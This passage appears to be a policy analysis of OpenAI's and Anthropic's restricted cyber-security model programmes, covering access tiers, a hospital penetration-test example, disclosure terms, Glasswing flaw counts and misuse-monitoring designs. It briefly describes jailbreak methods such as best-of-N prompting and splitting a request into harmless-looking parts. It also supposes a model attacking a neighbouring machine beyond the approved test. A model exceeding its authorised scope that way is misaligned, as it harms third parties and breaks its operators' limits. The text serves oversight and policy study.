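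Anthropic draws its line in nearly the same place. For Anthropic, internal use is work on the participant's own code, products and infrastructure. It also includes bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (telling a software maker of a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix), as long as the participant does this independently. External use is security work for customers, or a product that customers use, and Anthropic divides it into three kinds:

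- In a managed service, the participant's staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications only for Defense Access, the lowest tier, and data retention must be on.
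- An unconstrained product is any other customer-facing product, such as one where customers type their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet approve these.

The categories follow from Anthropic's view that direct access carries most of the risk. The company has promoted constrained access as the way to reach organisations that will never run a red team. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, hospitals, financial institutions and utilities were to use Mythos 5 through partners' tools for threat detection and incident response.

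To register a managed service, a firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme. Joining Anthropic's general partner network is no substitute for approval, because the *Claude Partner Network Agreement* gives members no right to use, resell or sublicense Anthropic's services.

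A participant may need this approval even when the system's owner has consented to the test. If a researcher looks for flaws in a hospital's website under the hospital's public bug bounty scheme, that is internal use. If the hospital hires a firm to look for the same flaws, the firm needs external approval, although the hospital has consented in both cases. A reasonable explanation is that a service can bring in any number of customers Anthropic has never checked.

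### A security firm tests a hospital

Suppose a hospital hires a testing firm to attack its patient website and its records server over two weeks. The hospital signs a letter that names both systems, the dates and the manager who approved the test. One of the firm's testers suspects a flaw in the records server and asks the model for a program that exploits it.

The request looks acceptable under OpenAI's addendum alone, because the hospital has authorised the target, the tester is the firm's own employee and nobody outside the firm has access to the credentials. But the firm is selling the test, so it needs partner approval under the onboarding guide. The firm could reasonably argue that the guide, a help page, cannot narrow a signed contract, since the addendum incorporates OpenAI's usage policies and Cyber Abuse Policy without mentioning the guide. Even if the firm won that argument, OpenAI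 could still add conditions or suspend access at its sole discretion.

Partners approved to provide a managed service may use the model to test customers' systems. OpenAI's August announcement, which Pipeline republished, lists red teaming and penetration testing among the work partners can do for customers.

Under Anthropic's rules, the firm needs Red Team Access and approval for its managed service. It can then run the test, but the rules limit what it may give the hospital, which will want to run the exploit again to check its repair. An exploit handed over exactly as Claude wrote it looks like raw output. If a tester has reviewed it, removed what the hospital doesn't need and put it in the final report, it could count as a finished deliverable. Anthropic does not say which exploits qualify, so the cautious course is for the firm to come back and run the exploit itself.

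The hospital can't avoid these approvals by joining a programme and letting the firm use its access. OpenAI bars sharing credentials with third parties, and Anthropic's named-team rule stops the hospital as it stopped the power company.

The firm might have another option at a military hospital. If the hospital's network is an approved government environment, a contractor may use OpenAI's government version there to support the approved work. A private hospital would qualify only if the government had validated it as protected infrastructure.

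The firm may later want to sell the hospital more than a test. The rules then work out as follows:

| What the firm wants to do | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Test its own office network | Ordinary approval is enough | Red Team Access is enough |
| Attack the hospital's systems with permission and deliver a report | Needs partner approval as a managed service | Needs Red Team Access and managed service approval |
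| Give the hospital a scanner that runs fixed checks and returns edited results | Needs partner approval as a product integration | Needs constrained product approval, for defensive work only |
| Let hospital staff type their own requests | Outside ordinary approval; partner products have bounded workflows | Not yet available |

Both developers thus let a hospital benefit from the restricted model through a firm but try to keep the hospital from directing the model freely. If a nurse reports a strange login at midnight, however, the hospital may need to ask the model a quick question, and a scanner with fixed checks can't take questions. The hospital's security staff would need their own approval to ask the model directly.

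### Where authorised testing ends

Many cases depend on whether the system's owner has given permission. If the tester uses the records-server program against another hospital that hasn't agreed, the work counts as abuse under both companies' rules. Even with permission, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, and physical-world damage in every tier. So the firm cannot use Claude to flood the hospital's patient website with traffic to test whether it stays up, even if the hospital asks.

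The wording of OpenAI's addendum is less clear. In its list of abuses, "unauthorized" comes before "access", the first item, and may or may not also apply to exploitation, evasion, lateral movement and the other items. If it doesn't, the list covers much of an ordinary penetration test. The exemption for authorised testing applies only if the activity doesn't "enable real-world harm". The records-server program would work against any hospital with the same unrepaired server, so a strict reader could say it fails this condition. OpenAI can hardly intend that, because its programme page lists exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming as permitted work.

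The general policies beneath these rules differ on breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which the addendum incorporates, prohibit the "compromise, or breach of another's system". Anthropic's policy prohibits malicious compromise of computers and networks but supports finding vulnerabilities with proper consent, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Consent is the better test for this kind of work, because a hired tester breaches systems on purpose.

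OpenAI's help pages give a second definition of cyber abuse, as compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. This includes dual-use activities "carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Both definitions appear under the name Cyber Abuse Policy, but they could lead to different answers in a dispute. The help-page version is easier to apply because a tester can check each step against the client's authorization letter.

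That comparison can show the tester when to stop. Suppose the tester finds a password on the records server that opens a maintenance system belonging to the maker of the hospital's scanners. The hospital's letter covers the records server, so logging in to the maker's system would exceed the authorisation, even though the tester was allowed to search the server that held the password. The tester should report the password and not use it unless the maker agrees to a test.

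The hospital's scanner is a harder case because the hospital operates it, but the maker may own it and control its software. OpenAI accepts work on systems that a participant owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test, and Anthropic asks in-house teams for approval from someone "with authority over the systems". Neither company specifies whose permission counts when the owner and the operator are different organisations. The firm should get signed permission from both the hospital and the maker, because it will have to answer to the AI developer if they later disagree.

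### How duties reach customers and contractors

In the hospital example, only the testing firm has a contract with Anthropic. If a hospital employee sells the exploit from the final report, Anthropic can enforce its terms only against the firm, which may have done nothing wrong.

A flow-down clause would put duties in the firm's own contract with the hospital. The hospital might have to confirm that it has authority over the systems, keep the exploit from outsiders and use it only to check repairs. The firm could then enforce those duties, but it might not want to, because the hospital is its customer and the harm may fall on somebody else. A stronger clause also gives the developer or cloud host the right to enforce the duties directly, as a third-party beneficiary of the contract.

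Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies to models that Google designates as advanced AI, and a customer must accept it for each project. By accepting, the customer lets Google keep prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 60 days and review them for misuse. If a reseller supplies these models to a buyer that has not accepted Google's own terms, the reseller's contract must impose equivalent duties on the buyer, so the buyer is still subject to the safety review. The contract must also give Google and its affiliates enforceable third-party rights.

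Google Cloud applies the clause to all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and all versions of OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The clause also covers recent Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them in Anthropic's cyber programme. But Google's addendum mainly deals with storing and reviewing data, and does not specify what a testing firm must require of a hospital that receives an exploit.

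Anthropic's Cyber Defender Partner Addendum would be the natural place for such duties, but the public programme rules name it without setting out its requirements. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic presents any extra programme terms before access begins. A firm should read the addendum then, before signing with a client, because it may need to add terms to the client's contract.

The standard OpenAI addendum mostly avoids the problem by allowing only the participant's own staff to use the model. Few outsiders then need to be bound by contract, and the participant is responsible for whatever happens under its credentials. This is simple, but it provides no way to control results that properly reach someone else, and the partner programme creates many such cases.

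Contract duties can pass down more than one level. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require its subcontractors to write a plan for handling customer data and send it to OpenAI at least 15 days before they store, process or transmit any. Each member of a subcontractor's team must acknowledge the plan before seeing the data. A developer could adapt this to testing firms by requiring each tester to acknowledge the limits of a client's letter before using the model on the client's systems.

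A developer can also remove the need for flow-down by making the customer a participant. Anthropic does this for some platforms that other companies build on Claude. The customer asks the platform for an enrolment link, applies directly to Anthropic and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic then knows who the customer is and has a contract with it. This gives the developer stronger control than a clause in the platform's agreement with the customer, but the developer must check every customer, which would be impractical for a scanner meant for thousands of small clinics.

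### Suppliers who do not own the model

The hospital will want promises from the firm too. It may ask that the model stay available for the whole test, that its behaviour not change halfway through and that nobody retain the hospital's data. The firm can't fully control any of these if it depends on OpenAI or Anthropic for the model.

A cloud host can be in the same position. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, meaning they do not store prompts and answers. Google Cloud can exempt an approved project from its safety addendum on that basis, but only if the model's provider approves, so Google cannot promise the exemption on its own. Anthropic, in turn, disclaims responsibility for cloud marketplaces and warns that changes to them may materially affect a customer's use of Claude. A firm that gets Claude through Google could find that each company says the other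 is responsible, while the hospital holds the firm responsible.

Some suppliers leave the customer fully responsible for following each model owner's rules. Scale AI, which supplies other developers' models, does this in its *Third-Party Restrictions*, an older example. Scale AI summarises the rules but does not warrant that the summary is correct, and it tells customers to investigate for themselves. The OpenAI summary covers GPT-3 and DALL-E and describes a policy as of November 2022. This is a weak flow-down for a restricted model, because a customer could follow the summary and still break the current rules.

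A Mondaq article on contracts for AI agents compares this dispute with one from the early years of cloud computing, when suppliers argued that a failure at their cloud host was like a power cut and not their fault. Customers replied that the supplier had chosen the host, managed the relationship and charged for the combined service. Over time, suppliers accepted some of the risk and covered it with backup systems, insurance or higher prices.

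The comparison with cloud hosting works only in part, as the article accepts. A cloud host mostly affected whether a service stayed up and secure, and engineers could plan for both. A change to the model can alter the judgments the customer is paying for while the service appears to run normally. The model supplier has better grounds than a cloud host for refusing to guarantee that behaviour, but the article argues that a blanket disclaimer leaves the customer with all the risk.

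As a compromise, it suggests that suppliers make firm promises about what they control and narrower ones about the model. The testing firm can promise which staff will use the model, which hospital systems those staff can access, what records they will keep and whether a person will review each result, because it controls all of these. It can't promise that OpenAI or Anthropic will keep answering its requests, but it can agree to tell the hospital promptly if access changes, finish the test by hand and refund the work it can't complete.

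The hospital could also ask the developer for direct rights, for example over how it handles the hospital's data. According to the article, these rights would add to the supplier's duties, but a developer might not negotiate them. A single hospital is unlikely to have enough bargaining power, so it will usually have to rely mainly on its contract with the testing firm.

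## What must participants report, and what must they be free to disclose?

Participants in OpenAI's cyber programme must tell the company when their details change and when they suspect that someone has misused their access. Published terms cover much less about reporting faults in the model, software flaws that participants find with it, and what the developer must report in return. The main dispute over software flaws in 2026 was about secrecy. The first members of Project Glasswing worked under agreements that limited whom they could warn about flaws, and Anthropic loosened those terms in May.

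A reporting clause should specify what triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due and what it must contain. The table gives the clearest published terms for each kind of report. They come from OpenAI's addendum, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and its Glasswing launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The row on software flaws describes an industry custom.

| Report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Content |
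|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts about the participant | An answer on OpenAI's intake form is no longer accurate or complete | OpenAI | Immediately, in writing | Not specified |
| Suspected unauthorised use | The participant knows of it or reasonably suspects it | OpenAI | Immediately | Not specified |
| Jailbreaks and other safety faults in the model | Anyone notices one (reporting is voluntary) | Anthropic | None | Enough detail to reproduce the fault |
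| Flaws in other companies' software | Someone finds one | The software's maker, then the public | Publication about 90 days after discovery | Varies |
| The developer's own results | Glasswing's launch | The public | Within 90 days | Lessons learned, and fixes that Anthropic can disclose |

### Changed facts and suspected misuse

OpenAI's addendum is inconsistent about which changes the customer must report. One sentence covers only "material changes" to the customer's answers, but the breach clause applies to any outdated answer. If the testing firm's main contact leaves, OpenAI's reasons for admitting the firm hardly change, but sending a short email is safer than arguing later about whether the change was material.

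OpenAI requires immediate notice of any suspected unauthorised use of the approved credentials, including use for a purpose it has not approved. The firm must therefore report not only a thief who copies an access key, but also its own tester if he tries the records-server exploit on a hospital that never agreed. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so the firm can't wait for its internal investigation to finish.

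The addendum's requirement to give notice "immediately" is strict but vague. It doesn't include a number of hours, an address for the notice or a list of what the notice should contain. A firm that has just discovered a stolen key will probably know only which key it was and whether it still works. A better clause would require those facts within a fixed number of hours and a full account some days later. The developer could then block the key at once, and the firm wouldn't have to guess about the rest.

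Honest reporting can also hurt the participant, because the same addendum lets OpenAI suspend access without a refund. A firm halfway through a large client test therefore has a reason to decide that its suspicion is not yet reasonable enough to report. OpenAI can catch some misuse through automatic monitoring, but perhaps only the firm knows whether a client signed the authorisation letter. The addendum doesn't promise more lenient treatment to participants who report promptly, though such a promise would probably lead to more reports.

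### Faults in the model

OpenAI's addendum doesn't separately require participants to report misbehaviour by the model itself, though the misuse clause would cover some cases. If the model is testing the hospital's records server and goes on to attack a neighbouring machine, the firm should report it, because nobody approved that use. If the model only answers a question that its safeguards should have blocked, the addendum doesn't clearly require a report.

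Anthropic's policy invites anyone to email reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems, with enough detail for the company to reproduce them. A contract could reasonably require more of participants, because they use the least restricted versions of the model every day and are likely to see faults that ordinary customers never encounter.

Such a duty would need a careful definition of a jailbreak, because the same answer can be a fault in one access tier and normal service in another. For example, exploit development is ordinary work under Anthropic's Red Team Access but not under Defense Access. The definition should therefore depend on what the participant's own tier allows. The clause should also name a secure channel for reports and state whom the developer may tell, since anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. Governments may also take an interest, since a jailbreak report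 preceded the US order that interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June.

### Flaws in other people's software

People who find software flaws customarily follow coordinated disclosure. They usually publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker produces one sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published documents clearly require participants to practice responsible disclosure. OpenAI's addendum permits it but doesn't require it, so a participant could find a serious flaw in a widely used program and tell nobody without breaking the addendum. Anthropic has a detailed disclosure policy, but it covers flaws that Anthropic itself discovers.

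There is a good case for requiring participants to report flaws to the software's maker, because AI developers justify restricted access largely by the flaws it will help to fix. A testing firm may object that its findings belong to its client. A hospital, for example, may not want anyone to learn that its records server is open to attack. The firm can usually meet that objection by reporting the flaw without naming the hospital.

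The AI developer has a weaker claim to receive every finding. It needs to know about misuse and model faults, but it can't repair another company's server software. A central collection of unrepaired flaws from hundreds of participants would also be extremely valuable to a thief. Glasswing nevertheless sent findings to Anthropic in its first weeks.

### How Glasswing's confidentiality terms changed

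When Glasswing began on 7 April, its partners signed agreements with confidentiality protections. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, findings went to Anthropic but did not reach defenders outside the programme. The launch page said that partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able" and that Anthropic would pass on what it learned to the whole industry.

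Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which stopped them from telling other organisations about critical flaws. His office published the letter on 18 May in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software, though he accepted that there should be some vetting of recipients. He asked for the same freedom in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and specifically for disclosure to the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

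Anthropic had already changed its terms by then. Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that Anthropic had told partners about it in the days before the letter came out. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, also dated the change to the previous week. Publishing the letter therefore can't have caused the change, though earlier private pressure may have contributed.

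Anthropic also disputed how the secrecy began. Its spokesperson said that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Such a request is plausible, since a bank would not want its competitors or the press to hear about holes it had not yet repaired. But this doesn't answer Gottheimer's main complaint, because a clause in a wider agreement can silence a partner as effectively as a separate NDA. The press accounts don't quote the clauses, so it is hard to know whether partners were barred from warning a software maker or only from talking more widely.

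Under the revised terms, partners may share findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, the maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public. They must still follow responsible-disclosure norms by allowing time for a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now warn community and regional banks. The reported change doesn't oblige it to, so a small bank outside the programme still depends on a larger competitor's willingness to share. The Next Web noted that critics of this imbalance wanted wider direct access to the model.

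### What an exception for warnings should cover

A participant has good reasons to keep its own weaknesses secret, and other people have good reasons to hear about flaws in software they share. A contract can accommodate both if its confidentiality clause has an exception, or carve-out, for warnings. The carve-out must cover what each recipient needs to know. In the records server example, the server's maker needs the full technical report, and perhaps the exploit, to write a patch. Other hospitals need to know which version is affected and how to protect it until the patch arrives. An authority may need to know how widely hospitals use the server and whether anyone is already attacking it.

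A workable carve-out would therefore include these terms:

- The participant may warn the maker, organisations that run the affected software, and the relevant authorities, without first asking the AI developer.
- Reports that the law requires are always allowed.
- A working exploit goes only to those who need it to repair or confirm the flaw.
- The client's name and the layout of its network stay confidential unless the client agrees or the law requires otherwise.
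- The same freedom covers dangerous faults in the model. Gottheimer's letter asked that participants be free to share "misuse risks" as well as software flaws.

The participant's other contracts need a matching exception. If the hospital's agreement with the testing firm forbids any disclosure, the firm can't warn the maker even if Anthropic allows it.

The difficult decision is when to warn other users. A message to 300 hospitals about an unrepaired server is unlikely to stay secret, and an attacker who sees it learns where to look. If attackers are already using the flaw, the hospitals should hear at once, because silence mostly protects the attackers. If no attacks have been seen and the maker expects a patch in 10 days, waiting is usually safer. A contract that refers only generally to responsible-disclosure norms leaves this judgment to the participant. That gives the participant flexibility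 but little protection if the AI developer later disagrees. The contract could at least state that a warning made in good faith about an active attack is never a breach.

### What Glasswing found

Anthropic partly kept its promise to report publicly when it published an update on 22 May, well within the 90 days. The update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed. It also withheld the full details of their findings because publishing them then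 would have put users at risk.

In October, CNA reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total covers every level of severity, so it doesn't show a thirteenfold rise from May. It comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't easily check the survey or the estimate.

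The evidence is better for Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, which it counts separately from the partners' work. It publishes a dashboard that follows each flaw from discovery to repair. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November:

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
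|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Manually reviewed | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. A confirmed finding is one that a reviewer, usually from one of six outside security firms, judged to be real, even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer will probably never fix it. "Patched" means that the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

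The reviewers also checked severity, and in May they agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%) were high or critical. The rest were either not real or less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the same percentage to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as such. That is reasonable if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, but the estimate would be too high if the firms had started with the most convincing cases.

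By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May but still low. Some of the remaining reports were recent, and others are presumably false, since nearly two-thirds of all reports went out without an independent check. Anthropic also misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them.

### An independent count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the software vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has tracked Glasswing's results since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue that he could attribute to Anthropic. They made up about 0.5% of the year's entries, and attackers had used only two of the flaws. These figures are evidence against the most alarming claims about Mythos, but they don't cover everything Glasswing achieved.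 Partners can repair flaws in their own systems without creating a CVE entry, and attackers may never get the chance to use a flaw that is repaired in time.

Garrity also examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of hashes, which are fingerprints computed from the details of each finding. Anthropic can publish a hash without revealing the flaw, and anyone can later check that the details match it. Participants could use the same method to prove when they knew about a flaw.

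The ledger listed 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counted 629 patches. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic withholds many details until the disclosure period ends, but it hasn't publicly reconciled the two numbers. Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and called the result a "staggering failure", which is too harsh because Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the candidates to maintainers. But he also found that the ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and early November, which is very slow.

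More than 1,600 entries were duplicates of other findings. Garrity asked how the share of true positives could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Much of the answer is that Anthropic's definition still counts a duplicate of a real bug as real. The percentage measures how often the outside firms agreed that a bug existed, rather than how many new and useful reports the maintainers received. After Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings in November, three of its totals fell, including the number of reports sent.

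A developer that promises to report publicly should also commit to regular dates and fixed definitions. Otherwise, outsiders will have trouble telling whether repairs are slow or the records are out of date. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. The ledger was then not updated until about the beginning of September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

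### The load on maintainers

Many of the maintainers who had to deal with the results of this scanning are volunteers. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

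Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up either. By 8 October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It therefore launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the findings.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, asked to join at the end of October. On 5 November they received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The scanner rated one vulnerability medium and the other 44 low. Each came with its own report and files to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg, who leads curl, pointed out that his project had asked for the scan and that someone else would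 probably have found the same flaws.

By 9 November curl had published 34 of the reports. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and it was still assessing nine. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's much higher 94.2%, because the outside firms had not reviewed the curl reports and a bug can be real without giving an attacker anything useful. Still, the maintainers had to spend time reading and rejecting each of the 19.

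Curl now spreads the work by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone may comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). This brings in more help with judging reports, but it also gives attackers an early look at minor flaws. For a critical flaw, the risk would outweigh the help, which is presumably why curl limits the practice to the lower severity levels.

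Requiring participants to report every flaw could make the overload worse. If 200 organisations each scanned the same library and sent their raw results to its two maintainers, most of the reports would be duplicates. The clause should require a person to confirm each finding first, unless the maintainer has asked for unchecked reports. It should also require the participant to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending a large batch. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic already promises both for most of its own reports.

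### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Maintainers will have less time to fix flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, though the 90-day deadline still applies to earlier reports. Anthropic aims to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It may grant 14 more days to a maintainer making progress. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. After 15 days without a reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It will generally publish full technical details 30 days after a patch.

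Anthropic's reason is that flaws no longer stay secret as long. If one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so an attacker may already know about a flaw that has been kept private for 90 days. Project Zero, Google's security research team, has reached a similar conclusion. It will cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

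The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that Project Zero's change could drive maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic has made some allowance for this. It will continue to send guidance with each report, exempts findings that no person has reviewed, and has given maintainers 30 extra days on serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day limit. None of these measures adds people to a small project, and the argument for speed holds only if somebody is available to write the patch.

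Anthropic's new timetable doesn't bind participants, who could still follow the older custom or set their own. A 90-day period written into a shared-access contract today may look too long within a year. It would be more practical to require participants to follow a named disclosure policy as it stands on the day they report a flaw.

### Deadlines set by law

Some reporting duties apply whatever the contract says. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, sold in the EU, and California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models. According to common summaries, a manufacturer has 24 hours to give its first warning about a flaw that attackers are already using, and a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company should check both figures and their exceptions in the current legal texts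 before relying on them in a contract.

Neither law binds an organisation merely because it has joined a shared-access arrangement. In the hospital example, the EU duty would fall on the maker of the records server, if it sells in the EU, and the Californian duty on the company that developed the model. The testing firm would have no duty under either law. Many of Glasswing's partners, however, make software or devices themselves, so a partner might have to report to an authority about its own product within days, without waiting for an AI developer to approve the disclosure.

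Both laws also make participants' reports more important in practice. A manufacturer can't warn an authority about an attack it hasn't heard of, and a developer may learn of a serious fault in its model only when a participant describes it. If the testing firm sees an attacker using the records-server flaw, it should tell the manufacturer the same day, even though the legal deadline doesn't apply to the firm.

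## How can a developer check use without exposing participants' data?

A developer can have automated software search a participant's records for misuse while the participant keeps the records and decides which people may read them. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced versions of this design in the second half of 2026. It exposes less data than giving the records to the developer, but when the software raises an alert, the developer depends on the participant to find out what happened.

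The records are sensitive because of the work participants do. When the testing firm attacks the hospital, its prompts describe the records server and perhaps the rest of the network, and the model's answer may be a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw. Other participants paste in source code, client files or trade secrets. Keeping all this makes the developer's storage an obvious target for thieves, but without any records the developer can judge each request only on its own.

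Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. An attacker can also split a job into parts that look harmless. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Stolen accounts are also hard to spot, because each of the thief's requests may look like ordinary work.

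### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic began requiring retention on 9 June 2026, when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to every Mythos and Fable version released since. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. This exception probably matters more to a red team than to most customers, because authorised attacks resemble what the filters flag.

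No Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and audit logs. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data without the customer's express permission.

Many business customers had already negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that using the new models voided these agreements for that traffic and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic had expected complaints. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a company report conceding that the retention policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors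 did not follow.

Anthropic has since made exceptions, which it intends as an interim step towards its new system. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic also lets eligible members of its cyber programme who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. A participant with an exemption for Mythos or Fable can use all the programme's models on the same basis, but only for internal work. Anthropic may change or withdraw the Fable arrangement, including in response to misuse, and its filters still check each request as it arrives.

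The exemption covers only internal work, so a bank that tests its own servers may qualify. A firm that attacks a hospital's systems to test them is doing external work, so the exemption doesn't appear to cover that test, even though the prompts contain the hospital's secrets. Before the test begins, the hospital should ask the firm who will store the prompts and for how long.

### OpenAI's terms

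OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their prompts and answers from these logs. Admission to Trusted Access for Cyber does not include that approval. In June, OpenAI said that the programme is separate from zero data retention and does not grant it by default, but OpenAI did not forbid participants to have both.

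However, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for certain customers if it first notifies them in writing. It may then store their prompts and answers in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep the content that its filters flag and let staff read it. A participant should ask how much notice it would get, because a change during a client's test could cause the participant to break its promises to that client.

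OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a less intrusive system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Software looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can share the underlying records to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers with zero data retention.

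Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted OpenAI's preview with Anthropic's policy. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar design, which it had been working on with customers for months.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic described its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, but the system was not yet generally available in early December. Anthropic's cyber programme rules still listed it as a future option, and participants on Amazon Bedrock without a retention exemption cannot use the programme there until the system is available. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity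 without retaining your data* (2026) lists Bedrock among the beta's platforms, so a Bedrock customer should ask Anthropic which statement applies.

The system works as follows:

1. Prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. The customer must keep them for 30 days.
2. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, scans the stored data from time to time. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the scans take 15 minutes.
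3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but does not include any prompts or answers.
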